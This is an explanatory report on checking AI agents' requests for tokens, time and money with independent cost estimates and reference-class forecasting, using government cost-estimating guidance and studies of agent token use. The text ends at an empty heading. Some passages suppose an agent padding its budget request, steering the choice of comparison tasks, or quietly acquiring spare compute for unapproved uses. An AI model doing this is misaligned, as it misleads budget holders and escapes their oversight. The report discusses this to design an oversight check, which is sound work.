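# Independent cost estimates as a check on AI agents' requests for compute, time and money

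## What an independent cost estimate checks

An independent cost estimate is a prediction of what a piece of work should cost, made by someone other than the party asking for the money. US law requires one for major defence programmes. GAO, the office that audits federal spending for Congress, describes it in its *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020) as the work of an organisation outside the programme's chain of command, using the same technical information as the programme's own staff. People who run AI agents can use the same check. When an agent asks for compute, time or money, a separate estimator predicts how much the task should need, and whoever holds the budget compares the two figures.

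Here, an agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, calling a language model and tools. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the program that feeds the model text, gives it tools and decides whether to continue. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers bill by the token. The request is the amount of compute, time or money the agent asks for. The estimator may be a person, an office, a program or another model, but it must be separate from the requesting agent. Actual cost is what the task used, as measured by the system that runs it. Padding is the part of a request beyond what the agent itself expects to need.

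AI agents can be expensive to run. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that agents repairing software used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, quotes Jiaxin Pei, one of Bai's co-authors, on why agents are hard to price: "you only see the token costs after everything is done".

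### One request from start to finish

Take an invented case. An agent has to repair a bug in a software library, and it asks for 9 million tokens.

The check begins with the task description, which gives the estimator the scope and requirements, such as which library to work on, which bug to fix and which tests have to pass. If the agent and the estimator are estimating different jobs, the gap between their figures means little. GAO found this problem with a Coast Guard icebreaker, where two official estimates were based on different versions of the ship's design.

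The estimator then produces its own figure. It may look up similar finished tasks, fit a statistical model, or do a trial run on a small piece of the work and measure the resources used. Suppose it concludes that the repair will probably take between 1.4 and 5.1 million tokens.

The agent's request for 9 million tokens is well above the estimated range, but that alone doesn't prove the request is too high. The agent may have seen something that the description leaves out, such as a test suite that prints thousands of lines every time it runs. The estimator may also be wrong. Besides approving or rejecting the request, the person or system that decides can ask the agent to explain the difference, or release 3 million tokens now and hold back the rest until the agent shows results.

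Once the work starts, the system running it records the resources used. At JetBrains, the software company Agarwal and colleagues studied, an internal gateway logs the time, model, tokens and charge for every coding-agent call. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka instead metered processor time, allowing each run 18,000 CPU seconds before the system refused to start new processes. Their meter left out the language model's own computation, so a run could stay within its budget and still use many tokens. A meter can also be wrong. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, corrected its own ledger, which had double-counted cached tokens and overstated some costs by a factor of 4.8 to 7.7.

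Last, the description, the request, the estimate and the actual cost go into a record that the estimator uses to price later tasks. The record shows what tasks used, which can differ greatly from what they needed. Agarwal and colleagues compared weeks in which JetBrains engineers made similar numbers of commits (saved changes to the code). Spending at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times spending at the 10th. Commits are a crude measure of work, and the engineers also used agents for many tasks other than coding. Still, the heaviest spenders were largely the same people throughout the five weeks, which suggests that spending depends on habit as well as workload.

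### Too low or too high

A request that is too low may be an honest mistake. GAO gives the example of a software project that is planned at 100,000 lines of code but ends up with 200,000; anyone who prices that plan correctly will underestimate the cost. The request may also be deliberately optimistic, since a low figure is easier to get approved, and stopping looks wasteful once half the money is spent. A request that is too high may also be a mistake, or the agent may have padded it.

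Defence officials built their checks mainly to catch requests that are too low. GAO says an independent estimate mainly reduces the risk that a programme will go ahead underfunded, and it traces many bad estimates to over-optimism. Catching high requests is a secondary aim, though GAO also mentions budget excesses, and agencies use a related kind of estimate to test whether a contractor's price is reasonable.

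With a goal-directed AI agent, the main worry is that it will request too much. An agent whose reward depends on finishing the task loses a lot if the budget runs out and nothing if some is left over, so it has reason to ask for plenty even without ill intent. The more serious case is an agent that has an unapproved use for spare compute or money. It could get them without drawing attention by requesting a generous budget for an ordinary task.

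An independent estimate tests whether a request fits the task, but it can't show whether the agent padded the request, because that depends on what the agent expected to use. The agents that Bai and colleagues tested tended to underestimate their own use. Such an agent might expect to use 2 million tokens, request 4 million, and end up using all 4 million. Half of its request would be padding, yet the request would match a good independent estimate. Another agent might sincerely expect to need 8 million tokens for the same task and request that amount. Its request would be twice the independent estimate even though it contained no padding.

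### What drives an agent's bill

The range of 1.4 to 5.1 million tokens in the invented case comes from agents rereading their context on every call. A harness sends the conversation so far to the model, which often replies by asking for a tool such as a file search. The harness runs the tool, appends the result and sends everything again. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median call in the JetBrains logs sent the model about 400 times as many tokens as it got back.

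Let the first call read L tokens, and let each call add g tokens (the model's reply plus the tool's output) to what the next one reads. Call number k then reads L + (k − 1)g. Summed over n calls, the total input is

nL + g·n(n − 1)/2

The first term is proportional to the number of calls, and the second grows roughly with its square. With L = 5,000 and g = 1,500, an agent that makes 40 calls reads 200,000 + 1,170,000 tokens, or 1.37 million. With 80 calls, it reads 400,000 + 4,740,000, or 5.14 million, about 3.75 times as many.

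Providers soften this with caching: they store context that the model has already processed and charge less for reading it again. exe.dev's *expensively quadratic*, a post by a developer of coding agents, gives the rates for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. Fresh input costs $5 per million tokens, writing to the cache a quarter more than that, reading from the cache a tenth of it, and output five times as much. At those rates the input in the example comes to the following, if everything new goes into the cache:

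| Calls | New tokens | Re-read tokens | Total input | Cost of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 63,500 | 1,306,500 | 1,370,000 | $1.05 |
| 80 | 123,500 | 5,016,500 | 5,140,000 | $3.28 |

Without caching, the two runs would cost $6.85 and $25.70. The discount is large, but even with it the longer run costs about three times as much as the shorter one.

Cache reads were the largest cost in these measured examples. In a $12.93 conversation analyzed by exe.dev, they made up half the cost by the time the context reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end. *Harness or Model?* splits one agent's cost into 58% cache reads, 17% cache writes and 25% output. Those are single cases, but Bai and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 repair tasks and found that cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of the work.

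Real context doesn't grow by an even 1,500 tokens a call, and the total input depends on when the tokens are added. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) give an exact rule in *TokenCast*. Every call in one stretch of work rereads the tokens added in the previous stretch, so the extra input is the number of added tokens times the number of calls that reread them. If an agent opens a 20,000-token file on the tenth of 40 calls, the remaining 30 calls reread it, which adds 600,000 input tokens. Opening the same file on the 35th call adds only 100,000, because five calls remain.

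The formula also assumes that nothing leaves the context, but some harnesses summarise or drop old material once the context gets long. This limits the size of a single call, but *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) points out that it doesn't limit the total, and the summaries use tokens of their own. Agarwal and colleagues even cite a test in which removing 38.4% of the tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again.

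### Why the same task costs different amounts

An estimator can look up L and estimate g reasonably well. The number of calls is the hardest to estimate because it varies even when the same agent repeats the same task. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 tasks. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in the extreme case token use differed thirtyfold.

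Runs of the same task can differ because a model normally picks each token partly by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, removed this randomness by setting the sampling temperature to zero, but success rates still varied from run to run because the servers that run models batch requests and round numbers slightly differently each time. When they compared transcripts token by token, they found that runs often diverged within the first few percent. One run might open the right file first, while another starts with a plausible wrong one, patches it, fails a test and goes back, and then includes all of that in every later call. Fixing the random seed may not remove the variation either, since the hosted model in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) accepted a seed and still gave varying output.

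Agents' use of resources tends to vary more between runs on harder tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents five times on each task and scored the consistency of their resource use from the standard deviation divided by the mean. For most models, the score fell as tasks grew more complex. An estimator is therefore least sure about the jobs likely to bring the largest requests.

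Changing the harness can affect the cost even more. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka priced the same job on the same model at $0.08 a run through one harness and $1.86 through another. The difference came mostly from how much input was read from the cache. A task description that omits the harness and the model therefore leaves out main factors in the price.

For these reasons, a forecast should be a distribution. Suppose the library repair is equally likely to take 40 calls or 80. Average use is about 3.26 million tokens, but neither kind of run uses close to that amount, and a budget of that size would cut off half the runs. Putting the average of 60 calls into the formula gives only 2.96 million, because the 20 extra calls in a long run add more tokens than a short run saves by making 20 fewer. A prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual amount with a stated probability, at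 least shows the spread. Ouyang and colleagues give 90% intervals with their forecasts. A single job outside such an interval proves little, since about one in ten should fall outside it.

### The cost of an attempt and the cost of a success

All of these figures are for one attempt, which the user pays for even if it fails. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the cost of a success on a given problem as the average cost per attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $2 and works 40% of the time, a success costs $5 on average. If attempts never work, the cost of a success is infinite, so no budget would be enough.

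Failed runs can use more tokens than successful ones. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested several harnesses and models on one software task, and the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found a similar gap, with 697,700 tokens for unresolved tasks and 258,700 for resolved ones, though the unresolved tasks may have been harder. The average cost per attempt has to include failed runs, or the estimated cost of a success will be too low. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) includes them by dividing the total tokens used across all trials by the number of tasks solved.

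An estimator also needs to be careful with success rates, because the rate for a batch of tasks is a poor guide to any one of them. One agent in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If every task had that chance on every attempt, five attempts would solve 88% of them, but the actual figure was 52.9%. A given agent has almost no chance of solving some tasks, and repeating them wastes money. *The Retry Tax* (2026), which reanalyses runs from the same experiment, argues that plain repetition can raise the cost per completed task.

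If an agent requests $5 to deliver a finished repair and an estimator predicts $2 for one attempt, the two figures may be consistent because they cover different amounts of work. Comparing them directly will raise a false alarm, meaning that the check wrongly marks an honest request as out of line. The task description has to specify whether the budget should cover one attempt or a finished repair.

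## Forecasting from the record of similar tasks

Once the estimator knows from the task description what a budget should cover, they can look up how much compute, time and money similar tasks took. The formal version of this is called reference-class forecasting. The estimator picks a reference class, which is a set of finished tasks similar enough to the new one to forecast from, and bases the forecast on the spread of their results, without trying to predict how the new task will unfold. Psychologists devised the method, but governments have used it most, to budget for roads and railways, so nearly all the evidence on it comes from construction.

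### The inside view and the outside view

The idea goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), which separates facts about the case at hand, such as the plot of a new novel, from the record of similar cases, such as how well novels usually sell. People rely on facts about the case even when these are scanty and unreliable, and they neglect the record of similar cases. In planning, this produces estimates that are too low. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent ones at 10% each, the chance of at least one is 65%. Kahneman and Tversky called this tendency to underestimate the "planning fallacy" and noted that it often persists even when guessing too low carries a penalty.

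*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) uses the term "inside view" for a forecast based on plans and scenarios for the case itself. The outside view starts from the results of similar cases. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's example of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to need 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then tried to recall how comparable teams had done. About 40% had given up, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished after eight years. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of the outside-view forecast a fluke, and claimed only that a well-chosen set of similar cases shows roughly where the answer lies.

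Kahneman and Tversky didn't want forecasters to throw away what they knew about the case. In their five-step procedure, the forecaster chooses a class, works out its average and spread, makes an intuitive estimate for the case, judges how well such estimates have predicted results, and then moves the estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = m + ρ(x − m)

The corrected forecast is m + ρ(x − m), where m is the class average, x is the intuitive estimate and ρ is the correlation between predictions and results. If ρ is 0, the best forecast is the class average. A publisher who correctly picks the better seller of two books 80% of the time has a ρ of roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. If she expects a book to sell 12,000 copies in a category that averages 4,000, the corrected forecast is 8,800.

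Knowing something about the case narrows the range less than one might think. Under standard assumptions, the interval for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the interval for its class, so a correlation of 0.4 makes it only 8% narrower. Kahneman and Tversky offered this as a suggestion and said that nobody had evaluated it systematically.

### From past overruns to a budget

Flyvbjerg, who studies large public projects, turned the idea into a routine for setting budgets. The estimator collects finished projects of one type, divides each project's actual cost by its estimated cost, and sorts the ratios. The budget for a new project is

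budget = E × Q(p)

where E is the first estimate and Q(p) is the ratio that a share p of past projects stayed within. The uplift is the percentage that this adds to the first estimate. Whoever holds the money chooses p by deciding how much risk of an overrun to accept.

The UK's Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. Its reference class for roads contained 172 projects, 80% of which had overrun their cost estimates by 32% or less. A motorway estimated at £100 million therefore needed a budget of £132 million if its funders would accept a 20% risk of overrun, or £115 million if they would accept a 50% risk. For rail, the corresponding increases were 57% and 40%.

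The first recorded use came that October, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, giving about £320 million. Reviewers from the engineering firm Ove Arup multiplied the base cost by 1.57 instead and got £400 million. They thought even that was probably too low, because the department had meant its uplifts to be applied at the decision to build, and the tram line was at an earlier, riskier stage.

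Ratios, such as the percentage overrun, let an estimator put projects of different sizes in one class. Kahneman and Tversky argued that development projects in different technologies may be too different to compare by cost, but that their percentage overruns depend on how realistically people plan, a factor common to many kinds of project.

### Twenty invented repairs

The record below is invented. It lists 20 bug repairs by one agent, with token counts in millions. The repairs are sorted by the ratio of tokens used to the agent's self-estimate, which is its prediction of how many it would use.

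| Rank | Self-estimate | Actual cost | Ratio | Rank | Self-estimate | Actual cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 11 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 12 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 13 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 14 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 15 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.90 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 1.05 | 16 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.00 |
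| 7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.10 | 17 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.40 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 18 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 19 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 1.30 | 20 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 7.00 |

Suppose the agent predicts 2 million tokens for its next repair. Half of the 20 past repairs used no more than 1.30 times their predicted tokens, so the budget at the 50th percentile is 2.6 million. Sixteen used no more than 2.00 times their predicted tokens, so the budget at the 80th percentile is 4 million. Covering the 90th percentile would raise the budget by another 2 million, to 6 million.

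Twenty tasks give only a rough estimate of these figures. If the repairs are independent draws from one distribution, there is about a 90% chance that its true 80th percentile lies between the 13th and 19th ratios, which are 1.6 and 4.0. The right budget for a 20% risk of overrun could therefore be anywhere from 3.2 to 8 million tokens.

The formula also has a weakness as a check on the agent because it starts from the agent's own estimate. The estimator can avoid this by using only the resources that past tasks actually used. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) allows this approach, listing total costs and unit costs as alternatives to overruns. For the invented repairs, the 50th percentile of actual use is 2.5 million tokens and the 80th is 4.2 million. Researchers who test cost predictors for agents use a similar figure, the median of past runs, as a baseline.

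| Agent predicts | Budget from ratios (50th / 80th) | Budget from past costs (50th / 80th) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2.6 / 4.0 million | 2.5 / 4.2 million |
| 6 million | 7.8 / 12.0 million | 2.5 / 4.2 million |

If an agent triples its prediction, its budget triples under the ratio method but doesn't change under the other. But the agent may have predicted 6 million because the repair really is large, in which case a budget of 4.2 million will run out.

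Kahneman and Tversky's correction gives an estimate between the average for past tasks and the agent's own prediction. The repairs averaged 3.34 million tokens. If the agent can tell which of two repairs will use more tokens 70% of the time, the correlation ρ between its predictions and actual use is about 0.4, and a prediction of 6 million becomes 3.34 + 0.4 × 2.66, or 4.4 million. The correction assumes that the agent's predictions are too extreme but right on average. This agent's predictions average only 1.9 million, so the estimator would have to correct for that underestimate first.

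### Why projects overrun

Past overruns help predict the next one only if their causes still apply, and researchers disagree about the causes. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and what he calls strategic misrepresentation, where promoters deliberately understate costs to win approval. In his data, the average overrun was 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads. Over 70 years, the errors neither averaged out near zero nor shrank as methods improved. He argues that they would have done both if poor data and crude models were the problem.

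*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, also sets out the opposing case. Love, Ahiaga-Dagbui and others argue that complexity, uncertainty and ordinary error explain overruns better than systematic bias does. They add that estimators can also be too pessimistic, and that estimating in groups may reduce individual bias. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) calls changes of scope a key explanation for overruns and suggests that they explain many of the extreme cases.

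A few disasters can pull up the average overrun even if the typical estimate is fair, because a cost can rise without limit but can't fall below zero. Flyvbjerg's averages alone therefore don't show whether estimates are biased. This explanation would fit the 5,303 IT projects that Oxford Global Projects collected, where the average overrun was 42% but the median was zero and only four in ten projects overran. It doesn't fit roads, because about eight in ten overran, and a fair estimator would miss about as often in one direction as in the other. The road figures still don't show whether the low estimates came from honest optimism or deliberate understatement.

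The uplift corrects for both steady optimism and steady error, so the estimator doesn't need to know which is the cause. It would easily correct the estimates of the agents that Bai and colleagues tested, which tended to underestimate their own token use. An agent that always predicts too much is no harder to correct in principle. If its tasks usually use half of what it predicts, the median ratio is 0.5 and the formula halves its next figure. That only works if the agent leaves the surplus unused. Flyvbjerg cites a saying among builders that reserves get spent because they are there.

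A change of scope needs different treatment because the original estimate no longer covers the work being done. If a user adds a feature halfway through a repair, the estimator should record a new estimate for the larger task. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) has a similar rule for transport schemes. Deliberate misstatement is the hardest cause to correct for, since the requester can change its figures in response to the uplift. Flyvbjerg wants independent bodies to review forecasts and people who repeatedly mislead to face penalties, because he doesn't expect better statistics alone to fix this.

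### Tests on real projects

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared reference-class forecasting with two common alternatives. Monte Carlo simulation adds up random draws for the parts of a project, and earned value management extrapolates from progress and spending so far. Reference-class forecasting did best for both cost and time. They tried four classes, from a broad sector down to projects by the same company, and the narrowest gave the most accurate cost forecasts. Later accounts disagree on how much data they had. Oxford Global Projects reports 56 construction projects, while Cantarelli and colleagues say the data came from one project.

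A larger test used 420 finished buildings in Turkey. As Oxford Global Projects recounts, Bayram and Al-Jibouri set uplifts from three quarters of the buildings and tested them on the remaining quarter. The uplifts made forecasts more accurate. In a companion study, the method worked best before the design existed, while regression and a type of neural network did better afterwards. This makes sense, because a finished design contains much about the building that the class average leaves out.

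The gains can be small. In *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam asked 76 project managers which properties make projects similar, then built classes from 52 real projects. Matching on one property improved cost forecasts by 1.1 percentage points on average, and matching on five improved them by 3.8. Time forecasts improved by 2.2 to 6.9 points. When the researchers also allowed for the spread of past errors in the uplift, cost forecasts became 4.1 points worse than the original estimates, probably because this overcorrected. An estimate raised to protect a budget against overruns is deliberately higher than the best guess, so an estimator shouldn't report one as the other.

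Some of the favourable evidence is weaker than it looks. At Sydney Water, 11 projects whose estimators combined reference classes with a risk model finished 3.5% under budget on average, while 30 conventionally estimated projects finished 5.2% over. But those budgets included contingency, so setting more money aside would also have pushed projects under budget. The results of the 11 projects also varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.9% against 9.6%, which extra contingency can't easily explain.

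Other studies found little or no benefit. Cantarelli and colleagues cite one on Icelandic transport projects, where forecasts were already fairly accurate and there was no clear reason to switch. For infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, a model based on the causes of past overruns beat reference classes. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* disputes the general finding that the method gives accurate estimates. A study of 65 projects at a chemical company concluded that the method suits only large, uniform projects.

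Oxford Global Projects still considers the method best practice, especially early in a project, provided that the class is similar and large enough and the projects aren't too small. The firm's database grew out of Flyvbjerg's, so its judgment isn't neutral, though the Turkish test is good evidence for the method. Agent tasks are small compared with all of these projects, but they are also far more numerous, which should make it easier to build a large class of close matches.

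### Which tasks count as similar

A repair to a Python library can be classed with other bug repairs, other jobs in that library, other Python tasks, or other jobs this agent has done since March. Each class has its own average, and no fact about the repair determines which class is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narrowing the class until everything matches doesn't solve it, because only the new task itself matches completely, and it has no record yet.

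In the invented example, the next repair might be in a large library where the agent has already done 24 jobs, most of them new features. Those jobs used a median of 7 million tokens, with an 80th percentile of 13 million. An estimator who budgets at the 80th percentile would set 4.2 million tokens based on the 20 repairs, or 13 million based on the 24 library jobs. Either choice is defensible, because repairs follow a common pattern of reproducing the fault, patching it and running the tests, but the library's large files and long test output will fill the agent's context whatever the job is.

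Now suppose that three repairs are in both classes, and that they used 3.9, 5.0 and 14.0 million tokens. All three are among the six repairs, out of 20, that used the most tokens. Three repairs picked at random would all land in the top six less than 2% of the time, so the library probably does matter and 4.2 million is probably too low. But three tasks are too few to estimate an 80th percentile.

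The UK's figures for bridges and tunnels present the same difficulty. Oxford Global Projects had 117 projects from around the world, but only six from the UK. For a bridge with a first estimate of £500 million, the budgets would be:

| Class | Projects | 50th percentile | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 6 | £755 million | £1,035 million |
| World, including UK | 117 | £600 million | £810 million |

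The firm found no statistically significant difference between UK projects and the others (p = 0.09) and recommended using the worldwide class. But with six projects, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The firm's general rule is to use a national class only if it has at least 20 projects. For roads, it had 202 UK projects and most of its tests found a difference, so it recommended the UK figures. Using them lowered the uplift at the 80th percentile from 47% to 37%.

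Twenty is a workable minimum, but the estimator still has to choose which properties to match on. Matching on more properties may make the past tasks more relevant, but it leaves fewer of them and so a less stable distribution. Kahneman and Tversky saw the same trade-off with books, and thought that other books on the same topic might be a better class than hardback novels in general or the author's earlier work. In the experiment by Servranckx and colleagues, forecasts improved as more properties were matched, up to five, and got slightly worse with a sixth. Their 52 projects can't show where that limit would fall for agent tasks, but an estimator with a long record can find out by forecasting old tasks from even older ones.

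The reference class should also match how much the agent knew when it made its estimate. Oxford Global Projects put the 80th-percentile uplift for rail at 60% for a full business case and 121% for the earliest outline, while the median uplift was 19% at both stages. An estimate the agent made before opening the code probably belongs with other early estimates.

The choice of class can greatly change the budget, which triples in the library case. A requester that can influence the choice can therefore get a larger budget without arguing about the number. Servranckx and colleagues warn that letting the project manager choose the properties that define the class can bring the inside view back in. The last step in the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), asking whether the project is more or less risky than its class, can do the same. The question is reasonable, but nearly every promoter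 can think of reasons why their project is safer. The Department for Transport demands evidence before it accepts an uplift much lower than its standard one. People who run agents could go further and write down the rules for choosing a class before any request comes in.

### A few very expensive tasks

One of the 20 invented repairs used 14 million tokens, more than any other and 21% of the total. Rare tasks that use far more resources than the rest make forecasting harder even when the reference class is right.

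Flyvbjerg suggests the 50th percentile for funders with many projects, since savings on some can offset overruns on others. But that budget is too small when a few projects cost far more than the rest. Budgeting each of the 20 repairs at the median of 2.5 million tokens would give 50 million in total, but they used 66.8 million. Someone who funds many tasks needs to budget for the average, which here is 3.34 million each. The average is hard to estimate from a short record because a single task can shift it considerably. Without the largest repair, it would have been 2.78 million. The department's 2024 guidance does recommend average uplifts, such as 30% for rail and 42% for IT projects at the full business case.

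Oxford Global Projects dropped the top and bottom 5% of projects before calculating even those averages. For IT projects, Cantarelli and colleagues cite a much higher average overrun of 73%, from 2022 work by Flyvbjerg and others. *Reference Class Forecasting and Machine Learning for Improved Offshore Oil and Gas* reports fat-tailed overruns in that industry too, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution.

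A simple model of such a tail is the power law, in which the chance that a task's cost ratio exceeds r is proportional to r^−α. If α is 1.5, doubling r divides the chance by about 2.8, however large r is. Tasks that pass r then have an average final ratio of α/(α − 1) times r, or 3r here. An agent that has used four times its estimate would, on average, end up using twelve times. Under this model, the expected remaining cost grows as a task runs further over its estimate, although people tend to assume that a job so far over budget must be nearly done. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and no amount of past data will give a stable figure for it.

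Stopping an agent's run is much easier than stopping work on a half-built bridge. A hard limit on tokens caps the loss, but it also distorts the record, because a run stopped at 5 million tokens is recorded as 5 million even if it needed 14 million. With that limit, the average for the invented repairs would fall from 3.34 million to 2.84 million. The 80th percentile, 4.2 million, wouldn't change because it is below the limit. The estimator should mark runs that hit a limit and shouldn't read from the record any percentile that falls above it.

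### Records that go out of date

Flyvbjerg found that cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years, so forecasters can put old and new roads in the same reference class. The road projects that Oxford Global Projects collected run from 1954 to 2019. Records of agent tasks will go out of date much sooner. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found a price gap between harnesses, which shows that a change of harness alone can make old costs useless for forecasting.

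Uplifts can shift even in construction, as the UK's revision shows:

| Class | Projects, 2004 | 50th / 80th percentile | Projects, 2020 | 50th / 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% / 32% | 977 | 16% / 47% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% / 57% | 355 | 19% / 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% / 55% | 117 | 20% / 62% |

The median uplift for rail fell by half. Since the reference class had grown almost eightfold, that may reflect a better sample rather than better estimates by rail planners. If the sample explains the fall, the old projects are still good evidence as part of the larger class, but if planners' estimates have improved, the old projects should be removed.

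Price changes are the easiest to handle. Oxford Global Projects compares estimates and costs at the same price level, and an agent's estimator can do the same by recording tokens and applying today's prices. It has to record each kind of token separately. If the provider halved the price of cache reads, the input cost in the earlier example would fall by 31% for the 40-call run and 38% for the 80-call run, so no single correction would be right for both.

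A new model also changes the number of tokens a task uses. It may need fewer calls for the same repair, or it may check its work more thoroughly and need more. Past ratios become less reliable because both the token counts and the model's self-estimates change. If each entry in the record includes the model, the harness version and the date, the estimator can at least see how many tasks match the current setup. Just after a change, hardly any will, so the estimator has to choose between a few relevant tasks and many outdated ones.

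Unlike construction projects, an agent's past tasks can be repeated to see how a new model compares. If five past repairs used 12 million tokens in total and the new model repeats them with 6 million, the estimator can halve the old token counts as a first approximation. Five tasks give only a rough figure, since token use can differ twofold between runs of the same task even when nothing has changed. The new model might also save most of its tokens on easy repairs and get stuck on hard ones as often as the old model did. Halving every count would then give about the right median but too low an 80th percentile.

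## Statistical models of agent cost and the agent's own estimate

A statistical model estimates a task's cost from measurable features, such as the length of the task description or which language model will do the work, using weights fitted to past tasks. It therefore uses more information about each task than a reference class, which treats all its tasks alike. The estimator could also ask the agent for its own estimate. Researchers tested both approaches in 2026, mostly on software repairs, and found that estimates made before work started were about equally accurate.

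### From lines of code to tokens

Software engineers have built cost models since the 1970s. The best known, Barry Boehm's COCOMO (Constructive Cost Model), computes person-months of work from the program's size in thousands of lines of code, then adjusts for factors such as the programmers' experience. But nobody knows how long a program will be until it is written. Allan Albrecht's function points avoid this problem by counting what the user will see, namely the transactions a program handles and the groups of data it keeps. The count doesn't depend on the programming language.

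Both methods predict human labour. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a model for projects in which agents write the code and people mostly check it. It has three parts:

total cost = tokens + human oversight + infrastructure

Human oversight covers the time people spend reviewing work and dealing with rejected work. Infrastructure covers servers, test environments and paid tools other than the language model. The token part starts from a base figure for each kind of task, such as fixing a bug or writing tests, at one of three levels of complexity. Two factors then raise it:

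revision factor = 1 + r × n

context factor = 1 + α × i/N

Here r is the share of outputs that reviewers or automatic checks reject, and n is the average number of extra attempts after a rejection. If they reject 30% of outputs and each rejection leads to 1.5 more attempts, the revision factor is 1.45. In the second formula, i is the task's position in a sequence of N tasks, and α is the largest possible proportional increase in cost from accumulated context. With α at 0.5, a task halfway through the sequence costs 25% more than its base figure, and the last one costs 50% more.

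El-Ramly works through two examples with made-up inputs. Adding one field to a form costs $0.38 in tokens and $6.51 in people's time. A complex feature, built with little supervision, costs $35.48 in tokens and $117.50 in people's time. If an agent's request for money includes the reviewers' hours, an estimator who prices only the tokens will miss most of the cost.

The model can't yet estimate the cost of a real task, because nobody has calibrated its constants or tested it on real projects. The full version needs base figures for ten kinds of task at three levels of complexity. El-Ramly recommends at least three pilot tasks for each of the 30 combinations, so an organisation would have to run at least 90 tasks, and might have to repeat them when it changes the agent or its underlying model. A smaller version with five to eight constants is possible but less precise.

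The formulas also have weaknesses that calibration may not fix. El-Ramly says the revision factor is probably too low, since a retry has to read the original task, the rejected output and the feedback. The context factor has a larger problem because it depends on i/N. Its average is about 1 + α/2 whether the sequence has 40 steps or 80, so doubling the steps only doubles the cost. In the formula for an agent that rereads its context on every call, going from 40 calls to 80 multiplied the input by 3.75. An estimator using ACEM would therefore need a different α for each length of run.

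### Features that predict token use

ACEM can also start from ratings that software teams already produce, such as story points, which are a team's estimates of how hard pieces of work will be. This helps only if work that is hard for people also costs more when agents do it.

Bai and colleagues checked this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Experts had estimated how long a developer would need for each fix. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between these estimates and the eight models' token use was 0.32. Leaving ties aside, this means that the task with the higher estimate used more tokens in about 66% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

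The ratings are therefore useful only for rough sorting. Of the tasks that experts thought would take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. El-Ramly accepts this finding and uses complexity levels only to organise the table of base figures, with the cost of each level taken from the pilot tasks. But if the levels overlap as much as they do in SWE-bench, each base figure will be an average of widely varying costs.

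The choice of model is a much more useful feature. On the same tasks, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The models' ranking by token use stayed much the same on the 230 tasks that all of them solved and the 100 that all of them failed, so the difference comes from how each model works rather than which tasks it can do. In the expensive models, about half of all file views and edits were of files the agent had already handled.

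### Twofold or thirtyfold

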